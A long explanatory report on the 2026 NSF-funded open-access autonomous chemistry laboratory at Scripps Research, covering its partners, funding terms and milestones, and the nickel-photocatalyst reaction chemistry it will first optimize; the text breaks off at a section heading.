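# The $19.5 million award for an open-access autonomous chemistry laboratory at Scripps Research

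## What was awarded, and who will do what

Synthetic chemists make molecules from other molecules, and they still do much of this work by hand. A chemist weighs out powders, adds a solvent, heats the mixture, measures the result, changes something and tries again. Machines have taken over parts of this work since the 1960s, when Merrifield and Stewart proposed an automated system for assembling peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Pharmaceutical companies now routinely use robots to run many small reactions side by side, a method called high-throughput experimentation. A more recent goal is for software to analyze the results and choose the next batch, and for chemists elsewhere to submit experiments over the internet.

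On 26 August 2026, Scripps Research, a nonprofit biomedical institute in La Jolla, California, announced a four-year, $19.5 million award to build an open-access autonomous chemistry laboratory. The money comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research. Scripps's partners are the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Sunthetics, a company that sells AI software to chemists. UCLA's *Abigail Doyle and collaborators awarded $19.5 million* (2026) gives the full announcement. The partners call the laboratory the Chemistry Node because it will be one of 20 sites, or nodes, in a national network of laboratories that users can program remotely. NSF calls the network the PCL Test Bed, for "programmable cloud laboratory", and had presented it five weeks earlier, on 22 July. The philanthropy Astera, which is adding its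 own money, published *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science* (Moss, 2026) the same day.

The award comes to a little under $4.9 million a year, close to the ceiling of $5 million a year that NSF (2025) set in its call for proposals. The total is also close to the average for the network, since NSF puts its own spending at $380 million for the 20 teams, or $19 million each. Pulse 2.0's *Sunthetics Selected For $19.5 Million NSF Autonomous Laboratory Initiative* reads as if Sunthetics had secured the whole sum, although it names Scripps Research as the leader. The announcement gives neither the split among the three partners nor a start date. The partners expect a finished system in the "fourth year", which runs to about the summer of 2030 only if the award started around the time of the announcement.

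Scripps Research says the node will be used to discover chemistry and train chemists. The training includes hands-on learning for students at two-year colleges, primarily undergraduate institutions and universities below the top tier of research activity. The announcement describes only plans. It includes no reaction that the node has improved and no measurement of its speed or reliability. This is normal for a grant announcement, but evidence of the node's performance has to come from elsewhere.

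### The facility before the award

NSF accepted proposals only from existing shared instrument facilities or laboratories of similar capability. Scripps Research had one, the Automated Synthesis Facility, which will house the node. According to the institute's announcement, the facility provides robotic systems, analytical instruments and dedicated staff to chemists within the institute "and beyond", so it already serves outside users. The partners plan to add remote access for chemists across the country and a link that feeds results back into the choice of the next experiment, which suggests that the facility lacked both.

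The node's core machine is a Big Kahuna, a robot from the manufacturer Unchained Labs that doses, heats and stirs small reactions. The announcement includes a photograph of the robot's arm gripping a vial, credited to the institute, which suggests that the robot is already in La Jolla.

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave Scripps Research an instrument grant for a robotic platform with a reactor module from the same manufacturer. According to the grant database Grantome, the module could run eight pressurized reactions in parallel, each at its own temperature and pressure, and draw samples without disturbing the gas above the liquid. Chemists without such a machine often had to set up a separate reaction for every time point they measured, which wasted time and costly materials. The grant record names the institute but not the facility, so it is unclear whether the node will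 inherit this robot.

### A reaction and its parts

Four chemical terms come up throughout the plans, and the making of aspirin illustrates them all. Students make it by warming salicylic acid with acetic anhydride and a few drops of a strong acid. Salicylic acid is the substrate, the starting molecule that the reaction transforms. The strong acid is the catalyst, which speeds up the reaction without being consumed, so a few drops are enough.

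Reaction conditions are everything a chemist can vary without changing the starting materials. Here they include which acid to use and how much, whether to add a solvent, how hot to make the mixture and how long to wait. Yield is the amount of product obtained, as a share of the theoretical maximum. If every molecule reacted as intended and the student recovered every crystal, two grams of salicylic acid would give 2.6 grams of aspirin. A student who ends up with 2.1 grams has a yield of about 80%.

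Unchained Labs' *Workflow Guide Big Kahuna for Process chemistry* (2021) divides reaction conditions into continuous variables, such as temperature, pressure, concentration and time, and discrete ones, such as solvents, catalyst precursors and ligands (molecules that attach to a metal catalyst and tune its behavior). A chemist can raise the temperature by one degree but can't choose an acid halfway between sulfuric and phosphoric. Any software that chooses experiments has to handle both kinds of variable at once. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Even a reaction simple enough for a school laboratory has 240 possible experiments if there are four acids, three doses, five temperatures and four reaction times to choose from.

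The node's intended targets are harder to make. They are specific small organic molecules of the kind used in medicines, agricultural chemicals and new materials, and some of the most promising methods for making them require several catalysts to complete their cycles at matched rates.

### One request, from idea to next experiment

Suppose that a chemist at a college without robots wanted better conditions for making aspirin. The problem is far too easy to need the Chemistry Node, but the request would take the same route as a serious one. In outline, the partners plan five steps:

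1. The user submits an idea through a web interface. To be of any use, the request would have to identify the substrate and the product, the conditions that may change, and the quantity to improve, which in this case is the yield.
2. The laboratory translates the idea into an executable experiment. "Try some other acids" becomes a list of vials, with the amount of each ingredient, the order of addition, the temperature and the time.
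3. The robot carries out the list.
4. Analytical instruments measure what each vial contains, and software turns the readings into results, such as a yield for every set of conditions. Scripps Research wants this to happen "agentically" and in real time. The announcement has no definition of the word, but it presumably refers to an AI agent, a system built on a language model that plans steps and uses software tools or instruments to carry them out.
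5. An AI system proposes the next set of experiments on the strength of those results, and the cycle resumes at the second step.

Brandon Orzolek, who leads the project, expects to have a closed loop, in which the fifth step leads back to the second, by the fourth year, open to a user "anywhere in the world". Until then, access to the node is to widen over several phases. Members of a laboratory at Scripps Research will be among the first to propose experiments and try out the system.

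The second step probably takes more work than its place in the list suggests. When chemists describe an experiment to one another, they leave out many details the listener already knows, such as how fast to add a reagent or what to do with a powder that won't dissolve. A robot needs those details in writing. NSF evidently expects users to still leave some out, since its call requires every node to provide technical staff who can help them.

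It is less clear what the user gets at the end. Orzolek speaks of turning an idea into "an end product", which sounds like a physical substance. Keary Engle, another of the project's leaders, describes the endpoint as useful data, such as a synthetic method that chemists can apply to their own problems. A user who requested aspirin would then receive a recipe for it instead of the aspirin itself. Engle's version fits the five steps better, because a search through many tiny reactions produces a lot of information and very little material.

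### Who leads which part

Orzolek is the scientific director of the Automated Synthesis Facility and the award's lead principal investigator. He says the aim is to treat synthetic chemistry "and its quirks" as a data science problem, and he puts reproducible, consistent data first among the needs the award addresses.

Engle, a professor at Scripps Research and its dean of graduate and postdoctoral studies, will lead the design of the catalytic experiments. This should give him a large say in which chemical problems the node takes on first, especially since the institute's own early users come from his laboratory. He wants test cases that are hard to optimize "manually, vial by vial".

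Abigail Doyle, a professor of chemistry at UCLA, will handle data-rich experimental design, quality control, and the integration of academic software tools. Data-rich design means planning a set of reactions so that a model can learn from all of them, including the failures. UCLA credits her with leading the NIH-funded purchase of two Unchained Labs robotic systems for its own high-throughput laboratory. UCLA and Scripps Research will have robots from the same manufacturer, which should make it easier to move procedures between them, although neither institution has announced a plan to do so.

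Daniela Blanco, the founder and chief executive of Sunthetics, will lead the work of integrating AI and developing the web interface. Her work covers the two points at which remote users interact with the system, when they submit an idea and when it proposes what to try next.

Her company's product, SuntheticsML, is a web application that recommends experiments to chemists who have no training in programming or machine learning. It uses Bayesian optimization, a method that picks experiments by weighing a model's predicted result against its uncertainty. The method appeals to chemists because it can work with little data, while many machine-learning methods need far more than a laboratory can practically collect. According to Pulse 2.0, the software can work from as few as five data points. That is plausible for starting a search, since five results can be enough to choose a sensible sixth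 experiment, though they cannot reveal much about a reaction with a dozen variables.

The published performance figures come mostly from the company. *Unveiling the Potential of ML and Small Data in Pharmaceutical Process Development* (2024), a conference abstract on the product, reports a two- to sixfold reduction in the number of optimization experiments, up to 75% less use of expensive or complex reagents, and increases of 9–12% in yields that chemists had already optimized. It does not identify the "competitive baseline" used for the comparison. Sunthetics also claims on a recruitment page, *Join Our Mission to Revolutionize Chemical Innovation* (2024), that customers innovate "up to 32x faster". The two claims do not strictly conflict, since saving experiments is different from saving time. But the page gives no measurement to support its larger number, so the abstract is the better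 guide to what a user of the node might gain.

In 2025, a joint team from the drug company Merck and Sunthetics won a green chemistry award for software that uses Bayesian optimization to design manufacturing processes. The citation, in ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Algorithmic Process Optimization (APO) for Pharmaceutical Development*, praises the software for handling problems with at least 11 input parameters and several goals at once, such as cost and material use. It gives no figures for the savings.

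The partners have not announced which software will propose the experiments, or whether outsiders will be able to inspect it. UCLA expects Doyle to work with open-source AI tools, while Sunthetics describes its own algorithms as proprietary. The laboratory could use both, with a user choosing between them or with one checking the other. Pulse 2.0 mentions open data standards, but these concern the results, and a laboratory can publish all its results while keeping private the program that chose the reactions.

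### Discovery and optimization

The partners aim at both reaction discovery and reaction optimization. Optimization means searching for conditions under which a known reaction works better. The aspirin request was an optimization problem, since the product was known in advance and every vial could be scored by its yield. Discovery means looking for a transformation that nobody has reported. There may be no agreed product to measure, and the most interesting vial may contain something unexpected, so a program that scores only the expected product would give that vial a zero.

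Robots have helped chemists discover new reactions and optimize known ones for larger scale. Science in the Classroom's *High-throughput screening of drug leads*, an annotated research report, cites earlier high-throughput experiments of both kinds, for which chemists have plenty of substrate. The report itself covers a third situation, in which the reaction type is familiar but the substrate is complex and precious. One example is a drug lead, a promising molecule at an early stage of the search for a medicine. Chemists rarely used high-throughput methods in this situation because a broad search would have used up the material. The researchers solved this by shrinking the reactions. They ran more than 1,500 experiments in less than a day, with as little as 0.02 milligrams of material in each.

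Engle's hopes for the node span these categories. One of his examples, a method for making a promising drug candidate, could well run into the shortage of substrate. Another, a new way to connect existing building blocks, is closer to discovery.

The more detailed parts of the plan focus more on optimization than on discovery. The one chemical problem that Scripps Research describes in any detail is optimizing processes for making particular molecules, and SuntheticsML is an optimization product. The case for discovery rests more on people, chiefly Doyle, whose role includes discovering new catalytic reactions, according to UCLA, and on the experiments that she and Engle choose to design. A closed loop that reliably raised yields would be a useful result, but the chemists would still have to decide what counts as an interesting new reaction and set up the system to detect one.

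## What the funding terms require, and by when

The only date Scripps Research has announced for the Chemistry Node is the fourth year, by which the closed loop should work. NSF set several earlier dates in its call for proposals (NSF 25-541), which it posted on 16 July 2025 with a deadline of 20 November. Every applicant had to submit a timeline containing NSF's minimum milestones, and a winning proposal becomes part of the award. The institute's proposal may contain earlier dates or extra promises, but it must have agreed to at least what the call required.

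### From six laboratories to twenty

In the call, NSF planned to spend $100 million on four to six awards. In July 2026 it announced 20 awards totaling $380 million. NSF gave no reason for the expansion.

The headline figure of $400 million includes money from the Astera Institute, which will support common data standards and new ways of publishing results. NSF puts Astera's share at "upwards of" $20 million, while Moss, writing for Astera, puts it at "up to" $20 million. The donor's figure is safer. Astera is adding only about five cents to each federal dollar, although NSF describes its investment as "matched". The University of Maryland, which won $17.3 million for a biomanufacturing node, overlooks Astera's share when it calls the whole $400 million an NSF investment.

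The idea of such a network is older than the policies NSF now cites for it. NSF held workshops on cloud laboratories in October 2023 and January 2024. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, recommended that NSF build a network of them. When NSF publicized the call, it also tied the program to the White House's AI Action Plan, which makes automated laboratories a priority. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI, by executive order in November 2025, the month proposals were due. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that more than 15 agencies are contributing. NSF now presents the PCL Test Bed as one of its core contributions to the mission. The mission may help explain the increase from six awards to 20, but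 it can have had little influence on the call, which was written months earlier.

In its 2025 publicity, NSF named biotechnology and materials science as the initial focus. Chemistry was the third of three examples in the call, and that example closely resembles the Chemistry Node. It describes a node that would let chemists who lack the equipment run high-throughput experiments on catalysts, and would give them large collections of catalysts to test. NC State won $20 million for a node called SPEED, which will also work on chemistry in solution. NSF requires nodes in the same area of science to collaborate, so the Scripps Research and NC State teams will have to agree on at least some methods.

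### The dispute over NSF's priorities

Critics of NSF's turn toward applied technology have focused on a different program, X-Labs, which will give perhaps half a dozen laboratories as much as $300 million each over six years. Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, first published by *Science*, that NSF had cut hundreds of basic science programs by 20% to 30% or more in 2026, although its overall budget had fallen by only 3%. His unnamed sources suspected that the agency was freeing up money for X-Labs. Julia Phillips, a former member of the board that oversaw NSF, told him that the shift showed "a total lack of understanding of how science is done". NSF declined to comment.

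Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" in an interview with Physics World. An NSF spokesperson replied that the laboratories would support high-risk research on technologies critical to American competitiveness, and that such research needs more money than the usual grants provide. That argument supports funding large projects, but not necessarily taking the money from basic research.

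The objection is weaker for the PCL Test Bed. Spread evenly over four years, $380 million is $95 million a year, or about 1% of NSF's budget, and many of the intended users are basic researchers. But the money could still be spent on other research. According to the same article, one unit in NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate lost 30% of its budget of about $260 million, or roughly $78 million. That is less than the network will cost in an average year. None of these reports shows that NSF moved money from that unit to the cloud laboratories.

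In *AI-Driven Autonomous Labs*, Agarwal supports the spending, arguing that the network will let a researcher at a rural institution use equipment on the other side of the country. She writes for the Association of American Universities, which asked Congress for such laboratories in June 2025 and whose members later won 14 of the 20 awards. Her argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much time the nodes give to outside researchers.

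### Money released one year at a time

NSF is making the awards as cooperative agreements, which means it expects to be substantially involved in the work. With an ordinary federal grant, the agency mostly leaves the recipient to run the project. For the PCL Test Bed, NSF staff will help the winning teams decide what counts as reaching each milestone, starting at a joint kickoff meeting.

NSF also releases the money one year at a time, subject to the availability of funds and to progress against measures that the agency and the teams have set. Rice University in Houston, which leads a node that will make materials for semiconductors, has a sister award. NSF's public entry for it, *PCL-Test Bed*, gives an estimated total of $19,928,016 for the period from 1 August 2026 to 31 July 2030. At the outset NSF had obligated, or legally committed, $4,977,740, about a quarter of the total. The other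 $14,950,276 depends on later decisions.

If NSF treated the Chemistry Node the same way, it would have committed a little under $4.9 million of the $19.5 million at the start. All of it would have gone to Scripps Research, because the call allows only one lead institution per project. The lead pays its partners through subawards, so UCLA and Sunthetics should receive their shares from Scripps Research.

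Teams must file an annual report at least 90 days before each budget period ends, and a missing report delays the next installment. For Rice, the first report would be due in early May 2027 if its budget year matches its award year. The first milestone is not due until August, so NSF may have to judge the first year's progress before then.

NSF's four-year commitment depends on Congress funding it each year. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut NSF to about $3.9 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Congress rejected a request for the same amount a year earlier and gave NSF $8.75 billion. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that lawmakers had made little public progress on the 2027 budget, which would probably pay for the second year of an award like Rice's. Cloud laboratories are probably safer than most of NSF's work because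 the White House counts them toward one of its priorities.

### What the award will "establish"

NSF opened the call only to existing facilities, although Scripps Research says the award will help "establish" a nationally accessible, fully automated laboratory. NSF said it would return without review any proposal that asked for money for buildings or utilities. It allowed modest requests for new instruments in limited circumstances.

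Most of the permitted spending is for running a laboratory. A team can pay the staff who operate the instruments, specialists in data and AI, and the scientists whose experiments test the system. It can also pay for maintenance, chemicals, computing, and connecting existing machines to the network. So for the Chemistry Node, the award establishes a service built around robots that Scripps Research largely already has.

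The call also requires any instrument bought entirely with the award to be fully available to the program, while a team may share an existing instrument with other work. Applicants had to list each instrument and the time they would make available on it, for example in hours per day. If the Big Kahuna was in La Jolla before the award, outside users may get only part of its time, and that share will matter more to them than the number of instruments.

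### The milestones

The table gives the main deadlines in the call. The dates in the last column assume that the Chemistry Node started in August 2026, as Rice's node did.

| Milestone | Latest time after the start | What the node must have ready | Assumed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha release | 1 year | Instruments, software and procedures in development, with users at the node's own site | August 2027 |
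| Beta | 1.5 years | Complete runs, from start to finish, of experiments on the node's chosen research problems | February 2028 |
| Robust user service | 2 years | Help for "friendly" users from outside the original project | August 2028 |
| Project end | 4 years | A plan for continued operation | Summer 2030 |

Between the second and fourth years, the whole network must also become ready for new users from institutions with few resources. NSF calls this stage Test Bed 2.0 and gives no exact date for it, but each node must reserve some staff and instrument time for new users in years 3 and 4. Workshops will recruit and train these users.

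Scripps Research's plan to start with Engle's laboratory and widen access in phases fits this schedule.

The milestones mostly concern whether the service exists and who can use it. None sets a required number of experiments, improvement in yield or failure rate. *NSF PCL Test Bed*, Baru and Vadati's slides for applicants, described the goal as "shortening experiment cycles by orders of magnitude", but the call has no milestone for speed. A slow laboratory that served a few chemists by August 2028 could therefore satisfy the published terms. The Chemistry Node may have agreed to numerical targets, however, because applicants had to propose their own measures of success.

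Assuming the same start date, the node would be about four months into its award by early December 2026 and about eight months from the alpha deadline. The August announcement came too early to report progress toward the deadline.

### Does a closed loop in the fourth year come too late?

Orzolek's timetable is compatible with NSF's. NSF requires a service for outside users by the end of the second year, but that service does not need a closed loop. A chemist could send in a list of experiments, receive the results and decide alone what to try next. NSF does require nodes to offer tools that let users apply AI to that decision. It "encouraged" teams to include some self-driving experiments, its term for closed-loop ones, during the first two years, but no milestone requires them.

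The team behind another node, PoLARIS, plans to move faster. *Globus Platform Will Enable Autonomous Laboratories for Materials Research* (Vasiliadis, 2026) describes PoLARIS as a $20 million laboratory for polymers and other soft materials, led by the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory. The team aims to run autonomous experiments from start to finish within 18 months and to serve outside users by the end of the second year. It expects to eventually run up to 300 experiments a day on more than 20 stations.

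The two goals are different, so the longer timeline at Scripps Research doesn't necessarily reflect caution. The 18-month target for PoLARIS covers research problems its own team chose at the start. Orzolek's fourth-year system would also have to handle requests from outsiders that the team hasn't prepared for. The Chemistry Node could run a closed loop on one of Engle's reactions well before it could offer closed-loop runs to outside users. Publishing such a result in the first two years would be a good sign that the larger goal was realistic.

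The later date leaves outside chemists little time to use the full system before the award ends. They will have about a year if it arrives at the start of the fourth year, and may have almost none if it arrives at the end. Either way, the team will have to plan for the node's future with little evidence of how many people want the finished service.

### After the grant

NSF told applicants that a key selection criterion would be the financial viability of their laboratories after the award. It wants a network that can sustain itself once NSF "and any other federal funding" has ended. On a strict reading, a plan to apply for another federal grant would not satisfy this.

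The call requires a plan but does not specify how long a node must stay open. Some of the award pays for development, which should cost less once the system works, but the robots will still need operators, repairs and chemicals. Apart from federal grants, the most likely sources of money are Scripps Research itself, philanthropists, companies and user fees. Fees would be hardest on the small colleges the node is supposed to help.

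## The chemical problem: reactions with several linked catalytic cycles

A catalyst converts starting material through a cycle of steps, the last of which returns the catalyst to its original form so that the cycle can begin again. The first chemical problem the partners have named for the Chemistry Node is to optimize reactions in which more than one such cycle must run at once. UCLA and Scripps Research compare the cycles to interconnected gears, because changing one variable can affect them all.

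The partners have not announced which reactions they will start with. Likely candidates pair a nickel catalyst with a photocatalyst, a compound that uses the energy of visible light to move electrons. Doyle helped found this field. According to *Kinetics of a Ni/Ir-Photocatalyzed Coupling of ArBr with RBr* (Ben-Tal and Lloyd-Jones, 2022), she and David MacMillan introduced such a pairing in 2014, and Gary Molander independently reported one the same year.

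### Two cycles in one vial

One widely used reaction of this kind joins a carboxylic acid to an aryl halide, a molecule with a halogen atom such as bromine attached to a flat ring of carbon atoms. *Moving Beyond Cyanoarene Thermally Activated Delayed Fluorescence Compounds as Photocatalysts* (2022) describes the proposed role of the photocatalyst. Together with the usual account of the nickel cycle, it gives six steps:

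1. The photocatalyst absorbs light and enters an excited state, in which it readily takes an electron from another molecule.
2. It takes one from the acid. The acid then loses carbon dioxide, which leaves a radical, a very reactive fragment with an unpaired electron.
3. Nickel inserts itself between the ring and the halogen atom of the aryl halide.
4. The nickel captures the radical and now holds both of the pieces to be joined.
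5. The two pieces bond and leave as the product. The nickel is now one electron short of its original form.
6. The photocatalyst passes its extra electron to the nickel, which resets both catalysts.

The photocatalyst supplies the nickel with radicals and electrons. The nickel removes the electron that would otherwise stop the photocatalyst from starting another cycle. Chemists still disagree about some details. In some proposed mechanisms, the nickel captures the radical before reacting with the aryl halide.

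The nickel cycle can depend heavily on the photocatalyst's cycle. *Rapid and scalable photocatalytic C(sp2)–C(sp3) Suzuki−Miyaura cross-coupling of aryl bromides* (2024) describes a related reaction that gave only traces of product in the dark without a photocatalyst, but a 77% yield with both the photocatalyst and light. The nickel started in its active form, so the light must have helped with a later step, probably the slow insertion in step 3. The choice of photocatalyst also matters. In the carboxylic acid reaction, replacing a standard photocatalyst with a new one lowered the yield from 99% to 72%.

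### Why the rates have to match

A toy model can show why the speeds of the two cycles matter. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that the light-driven cycle makes an intermediate, such as the radical, at a rate *a*. The nickel cycle turns the intermediate into product at a rate *bI*, where *I* is the amount present and *b* measures how quickly the nickel works. Two radicals can also meet and join, which wastes both. Such meetings become four times as frequent when the amount of intermediate doubles, so the model sets this loss at 2*I*². The amount of intermediate settles at the level where supply equals consumption:

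*a* = *bI* + 2*I*²

Solving for the intermediate gives *I* = (√(*b*² + 8*a*) − *b*)/4. The yield is *bI*/*a*, the share of the intermediate that becomes product.

| Supply of radicals (*a*) | Speed of nickel (*b*) | Intermediate (*I*) | Yield | Product per unit of time (*bI*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.12 | 97% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 80% | 8 |

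Making radicals ten times as fast without speeding up the nickel cuts the yield from 50% to 20%, because the radicals build up and destroy one another. If the nickel also works eight times as fast, the yield rises to 80%. The two rates can be matched without being equal, because the yield in this model depends only on *a*/*b*². Nickel that works twice as fast can therefore handle four times the supply of radicals with no loss of yield.

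A chemist who changed one factor at a time could miss the best conditions. Starting from the first row, she might try a brighter lamp, see the yield fall to 20% and go back to the dim one. She might then find a faster nickel catalyst and stop at 97%. That is the right choice if only yield matters, but if the reaction also has to finish within a working day, she has missed the last row, where product forms about eight times as fast at a yield of 80%. The brighter lamp lowers the yield by 30 percentage points with the slow nickel catalyst but by only 17 with the fast one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the setting of another.

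The model leaves out the feedback between the cycles. In the six-step reaction, a photocatalyst that cannot pass on its electron also stops making radicals, so a slow nickel cycle would partly limit the oversupply of radicals.

### Losses in real reactions

Ben-Tal and Lloyd-Jones measured how a real pair of cycles behaves by following one reaction under more than 40 sets of starting conditions. The reaction joined an aryl bromide to an alkyl bromide, whose bromine is on a carbon atom outside any flat ring. It used nickel, an iridium photocatalyst and a silane (a silicon compound that helps generate the radicals).

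Brighter light made the reaction proportionally faster but did not change the share of aryl bromide that became the desired product. That share depended on the amounts of silane and alkyl bromide, which did not affect the speed, so a chemist could adjust them separately from the light. The toy model would have predicted a lower yield under brighter light, so colliding radicals were evidently not the main source of waste here.

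The catalysts were harder to tune. Nickel absorbs some of the light that the iridium photocatalyst needs, and either metal can drain energy from the photocatalyst once it is excited. Under some conditions, adding more catalyst slowed the reaction considerably. Switching from blue to violet light was more useful, making the reaction about seven times as fast without producing more waste.

Losses like those in the toy model occur in related reactions that join carbon to nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur. Bena and Pieber (2025), in *Advances in NiI/NiIII-Catalyzed C(sp2)–Heteroatom Cross-Couplings*, review how the nickel in these reactions becomes inactive. Active nickel(I) can pair up into inactive dimers. Doyle's group found that the speed of this pairing varies by several orders of magnitude with the solvent. Another group found that the ligands that help nickel(I) react with an aryl halide also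 help it pair up. In the model, changing the ligand to raise *b* may therefore also increase the loss.

Nickel can also receive electrons faster than it can use them. It then clumps into a solid called nickel-black and leaves the cycle permanently. Pieber's group reduced this loss by using light of a longer wavelength or a more concentrated mixture. In reactions with an iridium photocatalyst, using less iridium also reduced it. Ben-Tal and Lloyd-Jones, by contrast, sped up their reaction with a shorter wavelength. The reactions differ in their catalysts and ligands, so a rule learned on one may not hold for another.

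### Counting the combinations

The search space is the full set of combinations that an experimenter allows. If a chemist is willing to try 12 ligands, 8 photocatalysts, 6 bases, 8 solvents and 3 temperatures, there are 12 × 8 × 6 × 8 × 3 = 13,824 combinations, enough to fill 144 plates of 96 wells. Varying one factor at a time from a single starting point would take only 33 experiments but would leave more than 99.7% of the combinations untried.

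Even this count is too low for a light-driven reaction, because it leaves out the amount of each of the two catalysts, the concentration of the mixture and the brightness of the lamp. Testing three settings for each of these four variables would bring the total to about 1.1 million.

Experience with one cycle does not always help narrow the list. *Decarboxylative Cross-Coupling Enabled by Fe and Ni Metallaphotoredox Catalysis* (2024) describes a reaction that pairs nickel with iron. A ligand the researchers had developed with Pfizer gave a 60% yield, while a common choice for light-driven nickel reactions gave 37%. Two ligands that had worked well with iron in earlier reactions gave only 11% and 3%.

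A robot can work through many plates, and an algorithm can skip most of the combinations, but both are normally used to find the best conditions for one pair of starting materials. Drug companies want to know which of thousands of pairs will react at all.

Doyle worked on that question with the drug company Novartis. Souza, Ricke and colleagues (2025), in *Applying Active Learning toward Building a Generalizable Model for Ni-Photoredox Cross-Electrophile Coupling*, considered 8 aryl bromides and 2,776 alkyl bromides, which could combine into 22,208 products. They trained a model to predict yields, and in each new round they tested the alkyl bromides whose predictions were most uncertain. The model's accuracy leveled off after they had made about 250 to 350 products, or 1–2% of the total. About 20 reactions with a new aryl bromide were enough to extend the model to it.

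This result is encouraging for anyone with a limited budget for experiments. But Souza and colleagues used the same reaction conditions throughout, so their model cannot predict how changing the ligand would alter the effect of changing the solvent. Combining their 22,208 products with the 13,824 sets of conditions above would give about 307 million possible experiments.

Doyle, Żurański and Gandhi also used machine learning to model interaction effects directly in a 2023 paper. The paper is listed in *Reaction Discovery & Development Optimization*, a publication list from C-CAS, a research center for computer-assisted synthesis. They tested the method on a reaction that replaces an alcohol group with fluorine. That reaction has no linked catalytic cycles, so the method may need more work before it suits the node's problem.

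The usual source of nickel(0), the form of nickel that begins the six-step cycle, spoils in air, so chemists handle it in a sealed glovebox. Engle's *Air-stable nickel(0) catalysts for organic synthesis* (2026) presents a family of nickel(0) compounds that need no glovebox and perform as well as the usual source or better. He reports that academic and pharmaceutical laboratories have adopted them quickly. The compounds could make it easier to include nickel(0) in a large screen. However, the reactions he lists are not specifically ones with linked cycles, and Doyle's past work addresses the node's first problem more directly than Engle's does.

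### Where understanding may serve better than searching

Doyle's most relevant recent paper is *Development, Application, and Mechanistic Interrogation of a Dual Ni Catalysis Approach* (Bucci, Perea and colleagues, 2025). It describes a search that stalled as the team tried to replace the chlorine atom in an alkyl chloride with a methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens. They used an iridium photocatalyst to make methyl radicals and nickel to attach them.

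In an early experiment, they cut the amount of iridium to a tenth. The yield rose only from 7% to 8%, but the main side product fell from 51% to 23%, and much more of the starting material remained. A program that scored only yield would have rated the two experiments almost the same.

Better ligands raised the yield to between 54% and 57%, but varying the nickel source, the ligand and the amounts of the ingredients did not raise it further. The team then tested the assumption that all the working nickel carried a ligand. If it did, removing most of the ligand should have impaired the reaction. Cutting the ligand from 1.5 molecules per nickel atom to 0.25 changed almost nothing, but removing it entirely lowered the yield. The team concluded that nickel probably had two roles, one with the ligand and one without.

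So they designed a separate nickel catalyst for each job. One pulls the chlorine atom off the starting material, and the other captures the methyl radical. Together, the catalysts gave a yield of 80% with the same total amount of nickel as before, compared with 31% and 13% when each was used alone. A chemist who had tested them one at a time would probably have discarded the weaker one.

An algorithm might have improved on 57%, but it could have found this solution only if someone had included mixtures of nickel catalysts in the search space. In the earlier example, allowing pairs of the 12 ligands as well as single ones would increase the number of combinations from 13,824 to 89,856, without counting different proportions within each pair.

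The insight also carried over to new substrates better than the exact conditions did. When Bucci and colleagues applied their best conditions to an alkyl bromide, the yield was 8%. A different ligand and more catalyst raised it to 78%, and the ligand that had been best for the chloride no longer worked as well. But the best ratio of the two nickel catalysts was the same for both substrates. For a new substrate, a chemist who understood the mechanism could start with that ratio and search mainly for the ligand and the amounts.

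A mechanistic idea can sometimes remove one of the cycles. *Ligand design broadens NiI-catalysed C(sp2)–heteroatom couplings of aryl bromides* (2026) starts from an additive known to help nickel reactions but that also reacted with the aryl bromide. The researchers reasoned that a bulkier version would not react with the aryl bromide and could bind to nickel so that the nickel itself absorbed visible light. This worked, and the reaction no longer needed a separate photocatalyst. A search for the best photocatalyst would have found this solution only if it had included the option of using no photocatalyst.

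The node could support this kind of mechanistic work as well as searching. It cannot replace the electron accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where Bucci and colleagues did some of their later experiments, but a robot could easily run the five mixtures with different amounts of ligand that gave them their decisive clue. Someone would have to request those experiments, though, because a program designed only to raise the yield would be unlikely to select five mixtures with similar predicted yields.

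### What a better method would be worth

Medicinal chemists value these reactions because they can attach carbon atoms with four single bonds, which give a molecule a three-dimensional shape. According to Souza and colleagues, drugs with more of these carbons tend to have better properties, which correlates with success in clinical trials. Companies have adopted the reactions quickly, especially for making large sets of related molecules to test. For that purpose, working on more substrates probably matters more than raising the yield by a few percentage points. Bucci and colleagues used their method to make new derivatives of the drugs celecoxib and lenalidomide, but it failed on the most crowded type of alkyl bromide.

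Yield matters more in manufacturing. If the starting material is the main cost, raising the yield of a step from 57% to 80% cuts that cost by about 29% per kilogram of product. The same saving may matter more for agricultural chemicals because they generally sell for less per kilogram than medicines.

Manufacturers would also want to use less catalyst. Nickel is cheaper than palladium, the traditional metal for such couplings, and drug makers must keep palladium residues very low. But according to Bena and Pieber, the nickel reactions they review often need as much as one nickel atom for every ten molecules of substrate, while palladium can work at parts per million or less. Bucci and colleagues used even more nickel for most of their alkyl bromides, about one atom for every six molecules, and added it in two portions a day apart.

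Conditions that work in a small vial may also fail in a larger vessel. Ben-Tal and Lloyd-Jones worked with dilute solutions in a layer less than half a millimeter thick, so the light was nearly uniform. In the deeper and more concentrated mixtures that chemists normally use, the light fades as it passes through the liquid. The two cycles may then be well matched only near the lamp, and a manufacturer would have to adjust the conditions again.

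## Automated: what the machines do and what they cannot

A task is automated when machines carry it out by following instructions people wrote. Scripps Research promises a "fully automated" chemistry laboratory, meaning that machines will do the weighing, mixing, heating and measuring. A laboratory could be fully automated in this sense even if a chemist chose every experiment.

High-throughput experimentation, usually done in plates of 24, 96 or more small wells, doesn't require a robot. *Automation isn't automatic* (Christensen, Yunker and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice with 96-well plates as semi-automated, with a robot dispensing sets of ingredients in advance and a chemist adding the rest with a hand pipette. Full automation is typical only for plates with 384 or 1,536 wells, which are hard to fill by hand. If the Chemistry Node ran 96-well plates with nobody at the bench,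 it would go beyond what was normal in 2021.

### One plate, from request to sample

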